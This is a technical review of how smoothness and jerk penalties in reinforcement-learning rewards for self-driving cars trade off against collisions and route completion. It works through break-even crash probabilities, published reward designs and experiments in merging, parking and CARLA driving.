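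The penalty also favours yielding less. A car that gives way at a junction may have to slow down, wait and pull away again, while a car that takes a smaller gap may be able to keep its speed. Taking the gap also saves time. Stopping less and yielding less should both lead to more collisions, because some of the stops and waits would have been necessary.

The merging study offers little support for either inference. Average speed seemed somewhat higher at larger jerk weights, but few episodes ended in a stop at any weight. Lin and colleagues also found that merging ahead of the next car on the main road generally involved less jerk than merging behind it, so a jerk penalty would favour yielding less. But the share of merges ahead was already above 80% and did not change significantly as the weight increased.

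### The car that does not set off

A smoothness penalty can also lower route completion, because a car has to accelerate to set off. If it never moves, it incurs no smoothness penalty.

The problem is greatest early in training, when the policy drives badly. Suppose that the reward is 1 for arriving, -1 for crashing and 0 for standing still. Without a smoothness penalty, setting off has a higher expected reward than standing still if the car has more than a 50% chance of arriving. If the trip also incurs smoothness penalties totalling 0.5, the chance has to exceed 75%. An untrained policy crashes often and drives jerkily, so standing still may earn more reward than anything else it has tried. If it then stops exploring, it never learns to drive well enough for setting off to be the better choice.

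Experiments outside driving have produced this kind of behaviour. *RLVP* (2026) found that success fell to zero in every training run that used a penalty without a reward for completing the task. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) trained a legged robot with penalties throughout the episode, including one for abrupt changes in action, but a reward for reaching the target only at the end. The policy learned to wait until the last moment and then run, because discounting makes later penalties count for less. The researchers added a small penalty for waiting far from the target. In driving, Shamass found that raising the CAPS weight too far made the policy's actions almost constant, which doesn't necessarily mean that the car stood still.

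Reward designers have tried to keep cars from standing still. *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026), on automated parking, penalises switching between forward, neutral and reverse, which can penalise the car for leaving a standstill. It also subtracts a fixed amount at every step so that the car does not stay put. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts 0.1 per step for the same purpose. Because the fixed amount is the same whether or not the car moves, it favours driving only if driving ends the episode sooner. In the 2024 reward, the forward-speed term probably matters much more, since moving at 1 m/s earns ten times the fixed amount.

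The problem also depends on how the penalty is applied to the reward. Subtracting it can make pulling away earn less than standing still. The comfort bounds of Jaeger and colleagues only shrink the progress reward, so a jerky start still earns more than standing still, unless it leads to a crash or a red-light violation.

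## Why can the same penalty cause more collisions?

A smoothness penalty reduces the reward for emergency manoeuvres. If the reduction is large enough, even a perfectly trained policy will accept some risk of a crash rather than brake hard. A policy can also learn to avoid hard braking early in training, before it has learned that hard braking prevents crashes.

### The price of a hard stop

In the merging study by Lin and colleagues, a successful merge earns a reward of 1, a collision earns −1, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. If the car goes from coasting to its full braking of 4.5 m/s² in one step, the jerk is 45 m/s³ and the penalty is $15\,w_j$, where $w_j$ is the penalty weight. At the highest weight in the study, 0.015, the penalty is 0.225. At 0.00075, the highest weight with no collisions in testing, it is 0.011.

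Now suppose that the car will crash with probability $p$ if it does not brake, and that braking removes the risk entirely. Ignoring discounting and the other reward terms, the expected rewards are

$$\text{no braking: } (1-p) - p = 1 - 2p \qquad\qquad \text{braking: } 1 - 15\,w_j$$

Braking earns more only if $p$ is greater than $7.5\,w_j$, which is about 11% at the higher weight and 0.6% at the lower one. If the car also releases the brake in one step, the penalty and both thresholds double.

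The car can also reduce this penalty by braking with a lower peak deceleration, though not by easing into the brakes. At the higher weight, each extra 1 m/s² of braking adds 0.05 to the penalty when the car applies it and another 0.05 when the car releases it. The extra braking is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a crash by at least five percentage points. A policy trained this way may brake too weakly for a hazard, as the merging car did in a sample collision at this weight.

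Discounting raises the thresholds, because the penalty comes immediately and the crash or successful merge comes later. If the crash is one second away and the end of the merge is five seconds away, the thresholds for braking become about 15% at the higher weight and 0.75% at the lower. Braking also delays the reward for success. At the lower weight, this delay discourages braking more than the jerk penalty does, because losing half a second reduces the discounted reward by about 0.03, while the penalty is 0.011.

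The same calculation gives very different thresholds for other rewards. The table counts both applying and releasing the brakes. The row for *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* assumes a weight of 1 for the jerk term.

| Reward | Manoeuvre | Smoothness penalty | Loss from a crash | Break-even crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, weight 0.015 | Brake at 4.5 m/s² | 0.45 | 2 | 22.5% |
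| Lin and colleagues, weight 0.00075 | Brake at 4.5 m/s² | 0.0225 | 2 | 1.1% |
| *Macroscopic Characteristics* | Brake at 4 m/s² | 1.33 | 50 | 2.7% |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | Brake at 6 m/s² for two seconds | 0.34 | 25 to 50 | 0.7% to 1.4% |
| *CORAL*, end of training | Half throttle to full brake and back | 0.06 | 60 | 0.1% |

In the last three rows, the loss from a crash includes only the collision penalty. A crash that ends the episode also forfeits all later reward, so the true thresholds are probably lower. Even so, the highest threshold in the table is more than 200 times the lowest. A smoothness penalty can therefore have almost no effect on emergency braking under one reward function and seriously hinder it under another.

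### How many crashes a reward tolerates

The break-even calculation is a special case of a method from Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. The method tests a reward without training a policy. It adds up the reward for three trips: one that succeeds, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car never sets off. It then finds the probability of success $p$ at which setting off and staying put have the same expected reward:

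$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

One of their examples is a 2018 reward by Isele and colleagues for crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 at every step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and it gains 1 for reaching the other side. With a crossing time of four seconds and a time limit of 20 seconds, the totals are:

- **Success:** $1 - 20 \times 0.01 = 0.8$
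- **Crash halfway:** $-10 - 10 \times 0.01 = -10.1$
- **Never setting off:** $-100 \times 0.01 = -1$

$$p = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} = 0.835$$

Setting off therefore earns a higher reward than staying put, even if the car crashes on almost one trip in six. On a path of about 20 metres, that is one collision every 0.11 km.

Knox and colleagues could apply the test to nine published rewards. Seven of them gave a trip that ended in a crash more reward than staying put. Even the strictest of the nine allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver has in the United States, by the paper's rough estimate.

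That strictest reward, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive, includes a smoothness penalty of 0.1 for each step with a non-zero acceleration command. Under this reward, driving scores better than staying put as long as no more than 3.8% of trips end in a crash. (The printed return for the crash trip appears to be a misprint, but the paper's formula gives this result.) Without the penalty, the figure would be 3.9%. The penalty makes the reward slightly stricter by this test because it makes driving less attractive relative to staying put. But a penalty can also discourage braking once the car is moving, and measuring that effect takes a separate break-even calculation.

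The merging reward also looks very lenient by this test. Stopping earns −0.5, so attempting the merge has a higher expected reward as long as fewer than three in four attempts end in a collision. If stopping also incurs the jerk penalty of 0.225, that threshold rises to 86%. Yet the policies trained at low weights had no collisions, because a safe merge was usually possible and earned the most. Such leniency matters mainly when every safe option loses reward.

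Comparing trips covers two of the paper's eight sanity checks. The other six look for:

- hints about how to drive that may change which policy is best;
- loopholes that trained policies exploit;
- outcomes that matter but are missing from the reward;
- outcomes that the reward counts twice;
- weights that the designers tuned by trial and error until the policy behaved well;
- published descriptions that leave out parts of the problem, such as the discount factor.

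A smoothness penalty can fall under more than one of these. Passengers care about comfort, so a reward with no term for it is missing an outcome. But a penalty on every change in steering also favors a particular way of driving, whether or not a passenger would notice the change.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all outcomes in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger would pay $10 to avoid a hard stop, braking hard would be worthwhile whenever it cut the chance of a fatal crash by more than about one in a million. A threshold of 11% is hard to defend on this scale, even though the merging reward does not distinguish fatal crashes from minor ones.

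This study was early work, and the nine rewards date from 2017 to 2020. Several later designs changed how comfort and collisions trade off. Jaeger and colleagues, who cite the study, argue that summing many reward terms creates local optima, which are policies that training can't improve through small changes even though much better policies exist. With one popular summed reward, some policies learned to wait at green lights because standing at the next red light would earn the full reward for correct speed. Jaeger and colleagues instead multiply progress by their comfort factor and end the episode after a collision.

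Multiplying the progress reward by a comfort factor still penalizes hard braking. A car that crosses two of the six comfort bounds loses a sixth of its progress reward for 50 seconds, while a car that crashes loses all of it plus one point. If the rest of the route takes less than 50 seconds, the break-even crash probability can approach 17%. It is much lower on a long route with weak discounting, because a crash also forfeits all the reward after those 50 seconds.

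*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) also multiplies the progress reward by a comfort factor, which can at most halve it. A collision anywhere in a 3.2-second segment replaces the return for the whole segment with −5. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) keeps speed and smoothness in the reward but counts collisions as a separate cost and limits its long-term total. The designer sets that limit instead of weighting collisions against smoothness.

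### Frequent penalties and rare crashes

The break-even calculation treats the probability of a crash and the effect of braking as known. During training, the policy has to learn both from experience, and the smoothness penalty provides far more feedback than collisions do. In the merging study's tests, an episode lasted about 79 steps on average, and the jerk penalty can apply at every step, while a collision can happen only once per episode.

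To learn that hard braking loses reward, a policy only has to brake hard. To learn that it prevents crashes, the policy has to get into danger, brake hard and then complete the episode safely. An untrained policy rarely manages the last part. Suppose it would crash later in the episode with probability $q$ even if it avoided the present danger. Avoiding that danger is then worth only $2(1-q)$ instead of 2, and braking with a total smoothness penalty of $c$ is worthwhile only if

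$$p > \frac{c}{2(1-q)}$$

If $q$ is 80%, the threshold at the higher jerk weight rises from 22.5% to more than 100%. Hard braking then loses reward even when a crash is otherwise certain. At the lower weight, the threshold rises from 1.1% to 5.6%. Both thresholds fall again as the policy improves, but that helps only if the policy still brakes hard sometimes.

The policy may not learn to brake hard enough to avoid a collision. Lin and colleagues add random noise to the car's acceleration command with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is less than 0.1 m/s² with the usual scaling of actions. Noise this small will not take a car from coasting to full braking, so the policy has to learn full braking through small improvements. But braking slightly harder often fails to prevent the crash. This reward also subtracts the same amount for a collision at any speed, so braking that only softens the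 impact increases the reward by almost nothing.

A simplified mathematical model shows how such a trap can form. Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, consider a learner that chooses one number $u$ per episode and receives

$$G(u) = -\frac{\alpha}{2}u^2 + g\,R(u)$$

The first term penalises effort at every value of $u$. The second is a narrow peak around a target value and is almost zero elsewhere. If the learner starts near zero, it receives almost no information about the peak, while the effort term keeps pushing it back toward zero. It therefore settles near zero, which Vastola and colleagues call "quitting", although the target would give a higher reward.

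In the simplest version of the model, this trap cannot exist if the learner explores broadly enough. The combined spread of the exploration noise and the peak has to exceed about 38% of the distance to the target, or 1.7 m/s² for a target of 4.5 m/s² of braking.

The model is only loosely comparable to driving. It penalises large actions rather than changes in action. Braking harder than necessary still prevents a crash, so the reward for braking is less narrowly peaked than the reward in the model. The model's learner also has no critic to estimate future rewards, and Vastola and colleagues expect that adding one would reduce the problem.

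Experiments with simulated robots provide more direct evidence that the timing of the penalty matters. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) trained one group of robots with the full reward from the start. They first rewarded the other group only for the task, then phased in the terms for how the robot should move. For the robot arms, these terms covered jerk, effort and smoothness.

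The delayed terms raised the success rate from 62.1% to 97.6% for the arms and from 52.4% to 65.8% for a mobile robot. Both groups ended with the same reward, so the difference must come from learning rather than from what the final reward favours. Success here means completing the task, so these rates do not show whether a car would learn to brake in emergencies.

Other designers phase in penalties for the same reason. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) multiplies them by a factor that rises from zero to one, because the robot could otherwise learn to stand still. *CORAL* also raises its smoothness weight during training. Knox and colleagues propose a different schedule. The collision penalty starts small, so that the policy does not learn to avoid driving, and then grows to its full value. If the smoothness weight stays fixed, the penalty for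 hard braking is largest relative to the collision penalty just when the policy is learning to drive. Starting with a low weight for both would avoid this.

Phasing in the penalty can solve only the learning problem. Once the weight reaches its final value, the break-even threshold applies as before, and further training can make the policy brake less.

### The room a gentle stop needs

The danger of learning to brake gently depends on how much extra distance gentle braking takes. Consider a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and ignore reaction time. If it brakes at once at 8 m/s², the acceleration limit that Abouelazm and colleagues use, it stops in

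$$\frac{15^2}{2 \times 8} = 14.1 \text{ m}$$

A car that stays within nuPlan's comfort bounds can brake at no more than 4.05 m/s², and jerk cannot exceed 4.13 m/s³. It stops in two stages:

1. **Building up the braking.** This takes $4.05/4.13 = 0.98$ seconds. The speed falls by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4.05 \times 0.98 = 2.0$ m/s, to 13.0 m/s. The car covers $15 \times 0.98 - \tfrac{1}{6} \times 4.13 \times 0.98^3 = 14.1$ metres.
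2. **Braking steadily.** From 13.0 m/s, the car needs another $13.0^2/(2 \times 4.05) = 20.9$ metres.

The gentle car takes 35 metres to stop, 21 more than the emergency stop. By the time it reaches its full braking, it has already travelled the full distance of the emergency stop and is still moving at 47 km/h. The lower deceleration accounts for about 14 of the extra metres, and the gradual build-up of braking for the other seven.

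The emergency figure is somewhat low, because real braking force also takes time to build up. With a jerk limit of 30 m/s³, the bound that Jaeger and colleagues use in CARLA, the hard stop takes 16 metres. A reaction time of half a second would add 7.5 metres to both stops.

Swerving within comfort limits takes less room than braking within them. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the same braking limits, along with a sideways acceleration limit of 4.89 m/s² and a total jerk limit of 8.37 m/s³. Within these limits, a car travelling at 15 m/s can move two metres sideways in about 1.2 seconds, while covering 18 metres of road. But the space beside it has to be free, and the car still has to straighten out afterwards.

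The bounds describe ordinary driving, but in dense traffic they would penalise even reasonable driving, so *Shift & Drift* (2026) raises the limits there to 6 m/s² and 6 m/s³. With these looser limits, the stop takes 26 metres. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that in simulated emergencies the correct response is often a hard brake or sharp swerve outside the bounds. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan's own comfort score falls to zero if the car crosses any one of these bounds.

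For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s, comfort and safety conflict when the time to collision is between about 0.9 and 2.3 seconds. With more time, the car can stop comfortably, and with less it cannot stop before impact, though hard braking still reduces the speed of impact. *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021) defines risk zones for hidden pedestrians by comparing the same two stopping distances, the shortest possible and the shortest comfortable.

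### Braking earlier instead of harder

An agent that foresees a hazard can brake earlier and avoid the crash with a smaller penalty. A car at 15 m/s needs a steady deceleration of 4.5 m/s² to stop within 25 metres, but only 2.25 m/s² to stop within 50 metres. Under the merging study's formula, this also halves the penalty for applying the brakes. The penalty therefore rewards the policy for detecting hazards sooner, which could make it safer than one trained without the penalty.

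The penalty also gives the policy a reason to keep a larger gap. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s when the one in front brakes at 8 m/s². If the car behind starts braking at the same moment but stays within nuPlan's comfort bounds, it needs a gap of at least 21 metres, or 1.4 seconds, to avoid a collision. Keeping that gap does not slow the car down in steady traffic.

*Comfort by Construction* provides a partial test of this argument. Its policies learned to drive in PufferDrive, a simulator built on recorded traffic, with or without hard limits on acceleration and jerk. The limits applied throughout training, so the policies had the chance to learn to brake earlier. Collisions still became more common:

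| Limits on the car's motion | Vehicles that collided |
|---|---|
| None | 0.48% |
| Extremes of human driving | 1.65% to 1.79% |
| Normal human driving | 2.12% to 2.39% |

The ranges cover three ways of enforcing the limits, each averaged over three training runs. The policies evidently did not anticipate danger well enough to make up for the lost emergency manoeuvres. They did not become especially cautious either. With the looser limits, the best of the three designs spent about 74% of its driving time at forward accelerations the paper classes as aggressive.

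A penalty might cause fewer crashes than these limits. The reward in this experiment had no comfort term, so it did not reward driving more gently than the limits required. A penalty rewards gentler driving at every level and still allows an emergency stop. The policies without limits also had an unrealistic advantage, because they could switch from full braking to full throttle within 0.1 seconds. Some of the crashes they avoided would probably have happened in a real car. The experiment is good evidence that limiting abruptness can cause crashes, but not that a penalty would cause as many.

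Training also cannot teach a policy to foresee every hazard. Suppose another car cuts in ten metres ahead while travelling 10 m/s slower. If the car behind braked at 8 m/s², the gap would shrink by about six metres before the speeds matched. Under braking within nuPlan's comfort bounds, matching speeds would take 17 metres of gap, so the cars would collide. The car behind could not have prepared by keeping a larger gap, because the other car moved into that gap.

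A pedestrian hidden behind a parked van presents a similar problem, except that the car can slow down in advance. To be able to stop comfortably within 14 metres, it would have to pass the van at about 9 m/s instead of 15. Most vans have nobody behind them, so the policy would lose time on almost every pass to avoid a rare crash.

Whether a smoothness penalty causes more collisions depends partly on how heavily future crashes are discounted. One of the rewards in the review by Knox and colleagues, from a 2018 CARLA system called CIRL, has a discount factor of 0.9 per 0.1-second step. A car at 15 m/s has to start a comfortable stop 2.3 seconds before it would reach the obstacle. At that point, discounting reduces the crash penalty to about 9% of its full value. At 0.9 seconds, when only a hard stop would work, the penalty is nearly 40% of its full value. A policy trained with this discount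 factor has little incentive to brake until gentle braking is no longer enough.

A strong reward for progress can also discourage caution. If the reward depends on distance covered, slowing down only delays it, and the policy loses reward only through discounting. Slowing down loses more when the policy is rewarded for speed at every step. A 2019 motorway reward in the same review gives 1 per step at 80 km/h and 0.5 at 60 km/h, and subtracts 10 for a collision. At 30 steps per second, one second at 60 km/h earns 15, while covering the same distance at 80 km/h earns 22.5. The difference of 7.5 is three quarters of the collision penalty, although a crash also ends the episode and forfeits the rest of the reward. If a smoothness penalty is added, the policy loses reward both for slowing down early and for braking hard later.

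## What have experiments found?

The most direct way to measure the effect of a smoothness penalty is to train otherwise identical policies at several penalty weights and compare them. Two early studies did this, one on motorway merging in 2019 and one on parking in 2022. In both, collisions became more common at high weights, but in the merging study a small penalty removed most of the jerk without causing any collisions. Newer experiments have instead changed the limits on the car's motion, the software that carries out its plans, or the whole reward, so their results are harder to apply to a penalty.

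### A jerk penalty in motorway merging

In 2019, Lin and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had systematically measured how reducing jerk affects the safety of cars trained by reinforcement learning. In their simulation, a car starts at 50 to 60 mph on a slip road, 100 metres before the merging point, and has to join a single lane of traffic moving at around 65 mph. A new car enters the main road about every two seconds. The merge succeeds if the merging car gets 100 metres past the merging point without stopping or colliding.

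At each jerk weight, they trained a policy for 1.5 million steps and tested it for another 1.5 million, which is about 19,000 merges:

| Jerk weight | Average jerk | Collisions in testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.68 m/s³ | None |
| 0.00075 | 1.52 m/s³ | None |
| Above 0.00075, up to 0.015 | Little further reduction | Increasing with the weight |

The small penalty, with a weight of 0.00075, cut the average jerk by 73%, from almost twice the paper's comfort limit of 3 m/s³ to about half of it. At this weight, driving with the original amount of jerk would lose about 0.11 per merge and the smoother driving loses about 0.03, while a successful merge earns 1. Since a difference of 0.08 was enough to remove most of the jerk, the jerk probably served little purpose.

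The highest weight is 20 times larger, so even the smoother driving would lose about 0.6 per merge. That driving already had little needless jerk, so the policy could reduce the penalty further only by giving up useful braking. This fits the break-even calculation, in which a higher weight raises the level of risk at which the policy brakes.

Two of the paper's sample episodes illustrate the change. In both, the merging car starts slightly ahead of a car on the main road and moves slightly slower. With a penalty weight of 0.00075, the merging car slows down a lot and merges behind the other car. With a weight of 0.015, it slows down enough for the other car to pass but then runs into it. Lin and colleagues think the heavy penalty probably kept the merging car from braking enough.

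The absence of collisions at low weights is solid evidence about the policies tested. With none in 19,000 merges, the true collision rate for such a policy is very likely below one in 6,000 in the same simulated traffic. The weight at which collisions begin is much less certain. The training algorithm, DDPG, can settle on a different policy each time it runs, and the results describe one policy per weight. Lin and colleagues give this as the reason their curves are not smooth. A second training run might have produced collisions at 0.00075, or none at a somewhat higher weight. The general rise in collisions is more reliable because it is based on several policies.

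The simulation also rules out the strongest emergency manoeuvres for the merging car by limiting its braking to 4.5 m/s², while cars on the main road can brake at up to 9 m/s² to avoid it. A merge counts as a success however hard those cars have to brake, so some of the collision-free merges may still have been dangerous. However, the simulator records a collision whenever the gap falls below 2.5 metres, and some of these collisions would be near misses on a real road.

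The sweep is therefore good evidence that a heavy jerk penalty can make a car brake too little within the range of ordinary braking. How much it would weaken a full emergency stop has not been measured.

### A steering penalty in a car park

Tanner (2022), in *Multi-Agent Car Parking using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated seven cars parking at the same time, in a car park where stationary cars filled about half the spaces. Tanner hoped that smoother driving would be safer, and subtracted reward at every step for turning at speed:

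$$r_t = -\frac{k}{\tau}\,|v_t|\,|\omega_t|$$

Here $v_t$ is the car's speed, $\omega_t$ is its turning rate, $\tau$ is the number of steps in a full-length episode, and $k$ sets the size of the penalty. Tanner trained the seven cars for 16 million steps at each of several values of $k$. As $k$ increased, the cars drove and turned more slowly but crashed more often. Tanner attributes the additional crashes to the cars avoiding sharp turns that would have got them out of danger.

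Tanner plots the crash rates but doesn't give the figures. Other tests in the same car park indicate their scale. When Tanner varied the discount factor, between 2.0% and 4.4% of episodes ended in a crash, with the fewest crashes when future rewards counted most. Because a setting unrelated to smoothness could halve the crash rate, a sweep of the penalty has to hold every other setting constant.

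This penalty depends on speed multiplied by turning rate, which is the car's sideways acceleration, and not on how abruptly the car moves. A car that holds the steering wheel still and drives around a bend at 3 m/s, turning at 0.5 radians per second, has a sideways acceleration of 1.5 m/s² and loses reward at every step. Braking hard in a straight line incurs no penalty, so the extra crashes cannot come from a direct penalty on hard braking.

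Parking requires tight turns, so the penalty may have made the task harder. A penalty on sudden changes in steering might not have the same effect.

Tanner also tried to improve safety in this car park by giving the cars larger outlines during training, so that they would learn to keep their distance. Like the smoothness penalty, this safety measure had a drawback. The cars did keep further apart, but they parked successfully less often.

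### Hard limits on acceleration and jerk

The experiment with hard limits in *Comfort by Construction* was much larger than the two early sweeps. The researchers trained each policy for two billion steps on 80,000 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested it on another 10,000. Every scene lasts 9.1 seconds, and the policy controls all the vehicles in it. A vehicle leaves the simulation when it reaches its goal, collides or drives off the road, so any that remain at the end have run out of time.

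The table compares the policy without limits with the best-performing way of enforcing them, which rescales the available actions at each step to fit inside the limits. The last column follows from the other three:

| Limits on the car's motion | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% | 0.53% |
| Extremes of human driving | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% | 0.75% |
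| Normal human driving | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% | 3.85% |

As the limits tightened, the collision rate rose and the goal completion rate fell. Random variation between training runs does not explain these differences, because the standard deviation across three runs was at most 0.04 percentage points for both rates.

However, the main reason for the additional failures changed as the limits tightened. The first set of limits lowered the share of vehicles that reached their goal by 1.85 percentage points, and collisions account for 1.17 of those. Tightening the limits to normal driving lowered the share by another 4.16 points, of which 3.10 were vehicles that ran out of time. Gentler acceleration probably kept some of them from covering the distance in nine seconds. On a longer route with a generous time limit, far fewer vehicles might run out of time.

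The limits probably removed mostly needless abruptness. Without them, the policies exceeded even the extremes of human driving on well over a quarter of their steps, and emergencies cannot be that common. But the researchers also saw spikes in acceleration and jerk just before sharp turns and collisions, when an abrupt manoeuvre could matter. A hard limit removes needless and potentially useful abruptness alike, while a small penalty might remove mainly the needless kind, as it seems to have done in the merging study.

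The way a policy controls the car can also affect collisions. One version commanded jerk instead of acceleration. Its acceleration stayed within comfortable limits, but its jerk could exceed even the extremes of human driving. It collided in 1.16% of cases, more than twice as often as the policy without limits. The limits on acceleration may explain part of the difference. The paper also argues that jerk control is harder to learn, because a single command barely changes the car's path. Adding jerk limits to this version raised its collision rate to 1.79% with the looser limits and 2.39% with the tighter ones, a smaller increase than for the policy that commanded acceleration.

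This is stronger evidence than either sweep provides that abrupt manoeuvres prevent some collisions in simulation, though a penalty, unlike a hard limit, would still allow such manoeuvres.

### Smoother braking with fewer collisions

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, made a car brake more smoothly and recorded fewer collisions. They started with VAD, an existing program that plans a path from sensor data, and did not retrain it. Their method first adjusts the planned path. An "execution layer" then turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. To test this layer, they compared it with VAD's original controller on 36 routes in CARLA, with the path adjustment switched on in both cases:

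| Measure | Original controller | Execution layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in brake command | 0.101 | 0.042 |
| Jerk, 95th percentile | 38.3 | 28.7 |
| Collisions | 16 | 10 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 4.98 | 3.18 |
| Average route completion | 75.6% | 75.2% |
| Routes completed | 22 | 22 |

The two smoothness measures include only time when the car is moving faster than 0.5 m/s, so a stuck car does not count as smooth.

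The execution layer does much more than smooth the brakes:

- **Speed limit:** a forward radar measures the distance to the nearest object that the car is approaching, and the layer lowers the car's speed to match.
- **Emergency braking:** if the time to collision stays below a threshold for several updates in a row, the layer applies the brakes fully.
- **Gradual braking:** otherwise, the braking force generally depends on how far the car is above its target speed. The layer still brakes fully when the target is close to zero.
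- **Backup path:** if the path adjustment finds no route that stays clear of other road users, the car follows the centre of its planned route.

The speed limit makes the car brake earlier. It is the highest speed $v$ that satisfies

$$0.4\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4} \le d - 2$$

where $d$ is the distance to the object in metres. The first term allows 0.4 seconds for the car to react, and the second is the stopping distance at 4 m/s². The car should stop two metres short of the object. At a distance of 30 metres, the limit is 13.5 m/s. At 10 metres, it is 6.6 m/s. A car that keeps to this limit rarely needs to brake hard for something the radar has already detected, and the emergency rule still allows full braking if the limit is not enough.

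Hu and colleagues removed the whole layer at once, so their comparison cannot show which part reduced collisions. Gradual braking probably helped make the ride smoother. The radar and the emergency rule are more obvious reasons for the fall in collisions, because the radar gives the car new information and the rule gives it a stronger response to danger.

The fall in collisions is also uncertain. Each version drove just over three kilometres, and if the layer had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 16 collisions to 10 would occur by chance about one time in three. On the full set of 220 routes, collisions fell from 8.19 per kilometre with VAD alone to 5.62 with the complete method, but that result includes the effect of the adjusted paths as well as the smoother braking.

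The experiment is still a useful counterexample to the idea that smoother driving must be more dangerous. Brake variation fell by more than half with no sign of an increase in collisions. But the car was not trained to avoid abrupt braking, and the layer is not penalized for braking as hard as it can.

### Comparisons of whole rewards

Some researchers train the same driving program with several complete rewards and compare the results. In *DriveMind*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025) tested their reward against 14 others in Town 2, one of CARLA's maps. Two of those 14 contain smoothness terms. The ChatScene reward penalises forward and sideways acceleration and abrupt steering, and it adds a constant at each step. The Chen reward combines smooth steering with speed, lane-keeping and a collision penalty.

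A later comparison retrained policies with both rewards in the same town, with pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles added to the traffic. SAC and PPO are two widely used training algorithms, and success means reaching the destination without a collision:

| Reward | Algorithm | Success, Wasif and colleagues | Success, later comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | SAC | 8% | 50% |
| ChatScene | SAC | 73% | Not tested |
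| ChatScene | PPO | 63% | 40% |

The two rewards ranked in the opposite order in the later comparison, but the gap between them there could be due to chance, since each figure comes from three trained policies on ten routes. The Chen reward's success rate, however, rose from 8% to 50%, a change far larger than the variation between training runs in either experiment. The traffic, the routes or details of the implementation must have had a large effect, so neither ranking is strong evidence about smoothness.

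Even a stable ranking would not isolate the effect of the smoothness penalty, because the rewards differ in many other ways. In the tests by Wasif and colleagues, the Chen policy averaged 21.4 km/h and the ChatScene policy 17.7 km/h with the same algorithm. That difference could affect collision rates regardless of any smoothness penalty, because a slower car has more time to react.

Wasif and colleagues write that the ChatScene rewards put smoothness ahead of completing the task, but their results offer little support for this. With the same algorithm, route completion was 88% for ChatScene and 29% for Chen, and none of the five test measures covers smoothness. They also report the average speed at impact but not how often collisions happen, and that speed can fall even if crashes do not become rarer.

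The later comparison does report how often cars crashed during training, but the ranking depends on the unit. ChatScene had more collisions per episode than Chen (0.82 versus 0.29) but fewer per kilometre (1.66 versus 2.71). The distances driven do not explain the reversal, because dividing each per-episode rate by the average distance would give about 1.2 collisions per kilometre for ChatScene and 0.5 for Chen. The published per-kilometre figures may be averages of the rates in separate episodes, which would give a crash after a few metres a very large weight.

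The ChatScene policy also did much worse in traffic. It completed 90% of the test routes without a collision on empty roads, 40% with 20 other vehicles, and 20% with 40. A car that drives smoothly but reacts too weakly to others would be expected to show this pattern. But policies trained with other rewards also succeeded less often in dense traffic, so the smoothness terms may not be the cause.

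Removing part of a single reward can be more informative, but only if the part is small enough to isolate the smoothness term. Wasif and colleagues removed a component that multiplies four factors: speed, lane position, heading and lateral stability. Only lateral stability is a smoothness term. Without the component, the car averaged 0.58 km/h and never reached its destination. Losing the speed factor could by itself explain this, so the result does not show that a car needs a smoothness term to finish its route.

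### Can one penalty raise both completion and collisions?

A smoothness penalty might help a car finish more routes but also make it crash more often. The clearest evidence would be a controlled ablation in which researchers train the same policy with and without the penalty, change nothing else, and find that route completion and collision rates are both higher with it. A limited literature search found no such result.

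The evidence that smoothing can both help a car finish and cause collisions comes from separate experiments. In the overtaking study by Liang and colleagues, steadier steering kept the car in its lane and let it finish more often, and collisions fell in most of the smoothed versions. In the merging study, a heavy jerk penalty caused collisions, but there is no evidence that it helped the car finish. The two studies used different tasks, controls and forms of smoothing. Each effect is plausible on its own, but it is conjecture that both occur at the same penalty weight.

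The existing sweeps were also poorly suited to finding an increase in both arrivals and collisions. If a collision ends the episode, every episode ends with an arrival, a collision or some other failure, such as leaving the lane or running out of time. Arrivals and collisions can therefore both increase only if other failures become less common. Suppose that 60% of cars arrive, 10% crash and 30% get stuck. A penalty that raised arrivals to 70% and crashes to 20% would have to cut stuck cars to 10%.

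In the merging study, the car rarely stopped at any weight, so almost every episode without a collision was a success. In *Comfort by Construction*, only 0.78% of vehicles left the road or ran out of time when there were no limits, so smoother driving could not have increased arrivals by more than 0.78 percentage points without also preventing collisions.

A task in which cars often get stuck would be a better test, because it leaves more room for both numbers to rise.

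Completion and collision rates can more easily rise together when completion means the average share of the route covered. If a car that used to get stuck after 20% of its route now crashes after 80%, both measures rise, even though no more cars finish their routes.

In two experiments, route completion and collisions rose or fell together, but for other reasons. When Hu and colleagues removed the term that rewards forward progress from their path adjustment, average route completion fell from 75.2% to 57.6% and collisions fell from 3.18 to 0.79 per kilometre. They caution that a car that stalls may never reach the dangerous part of a scenario.

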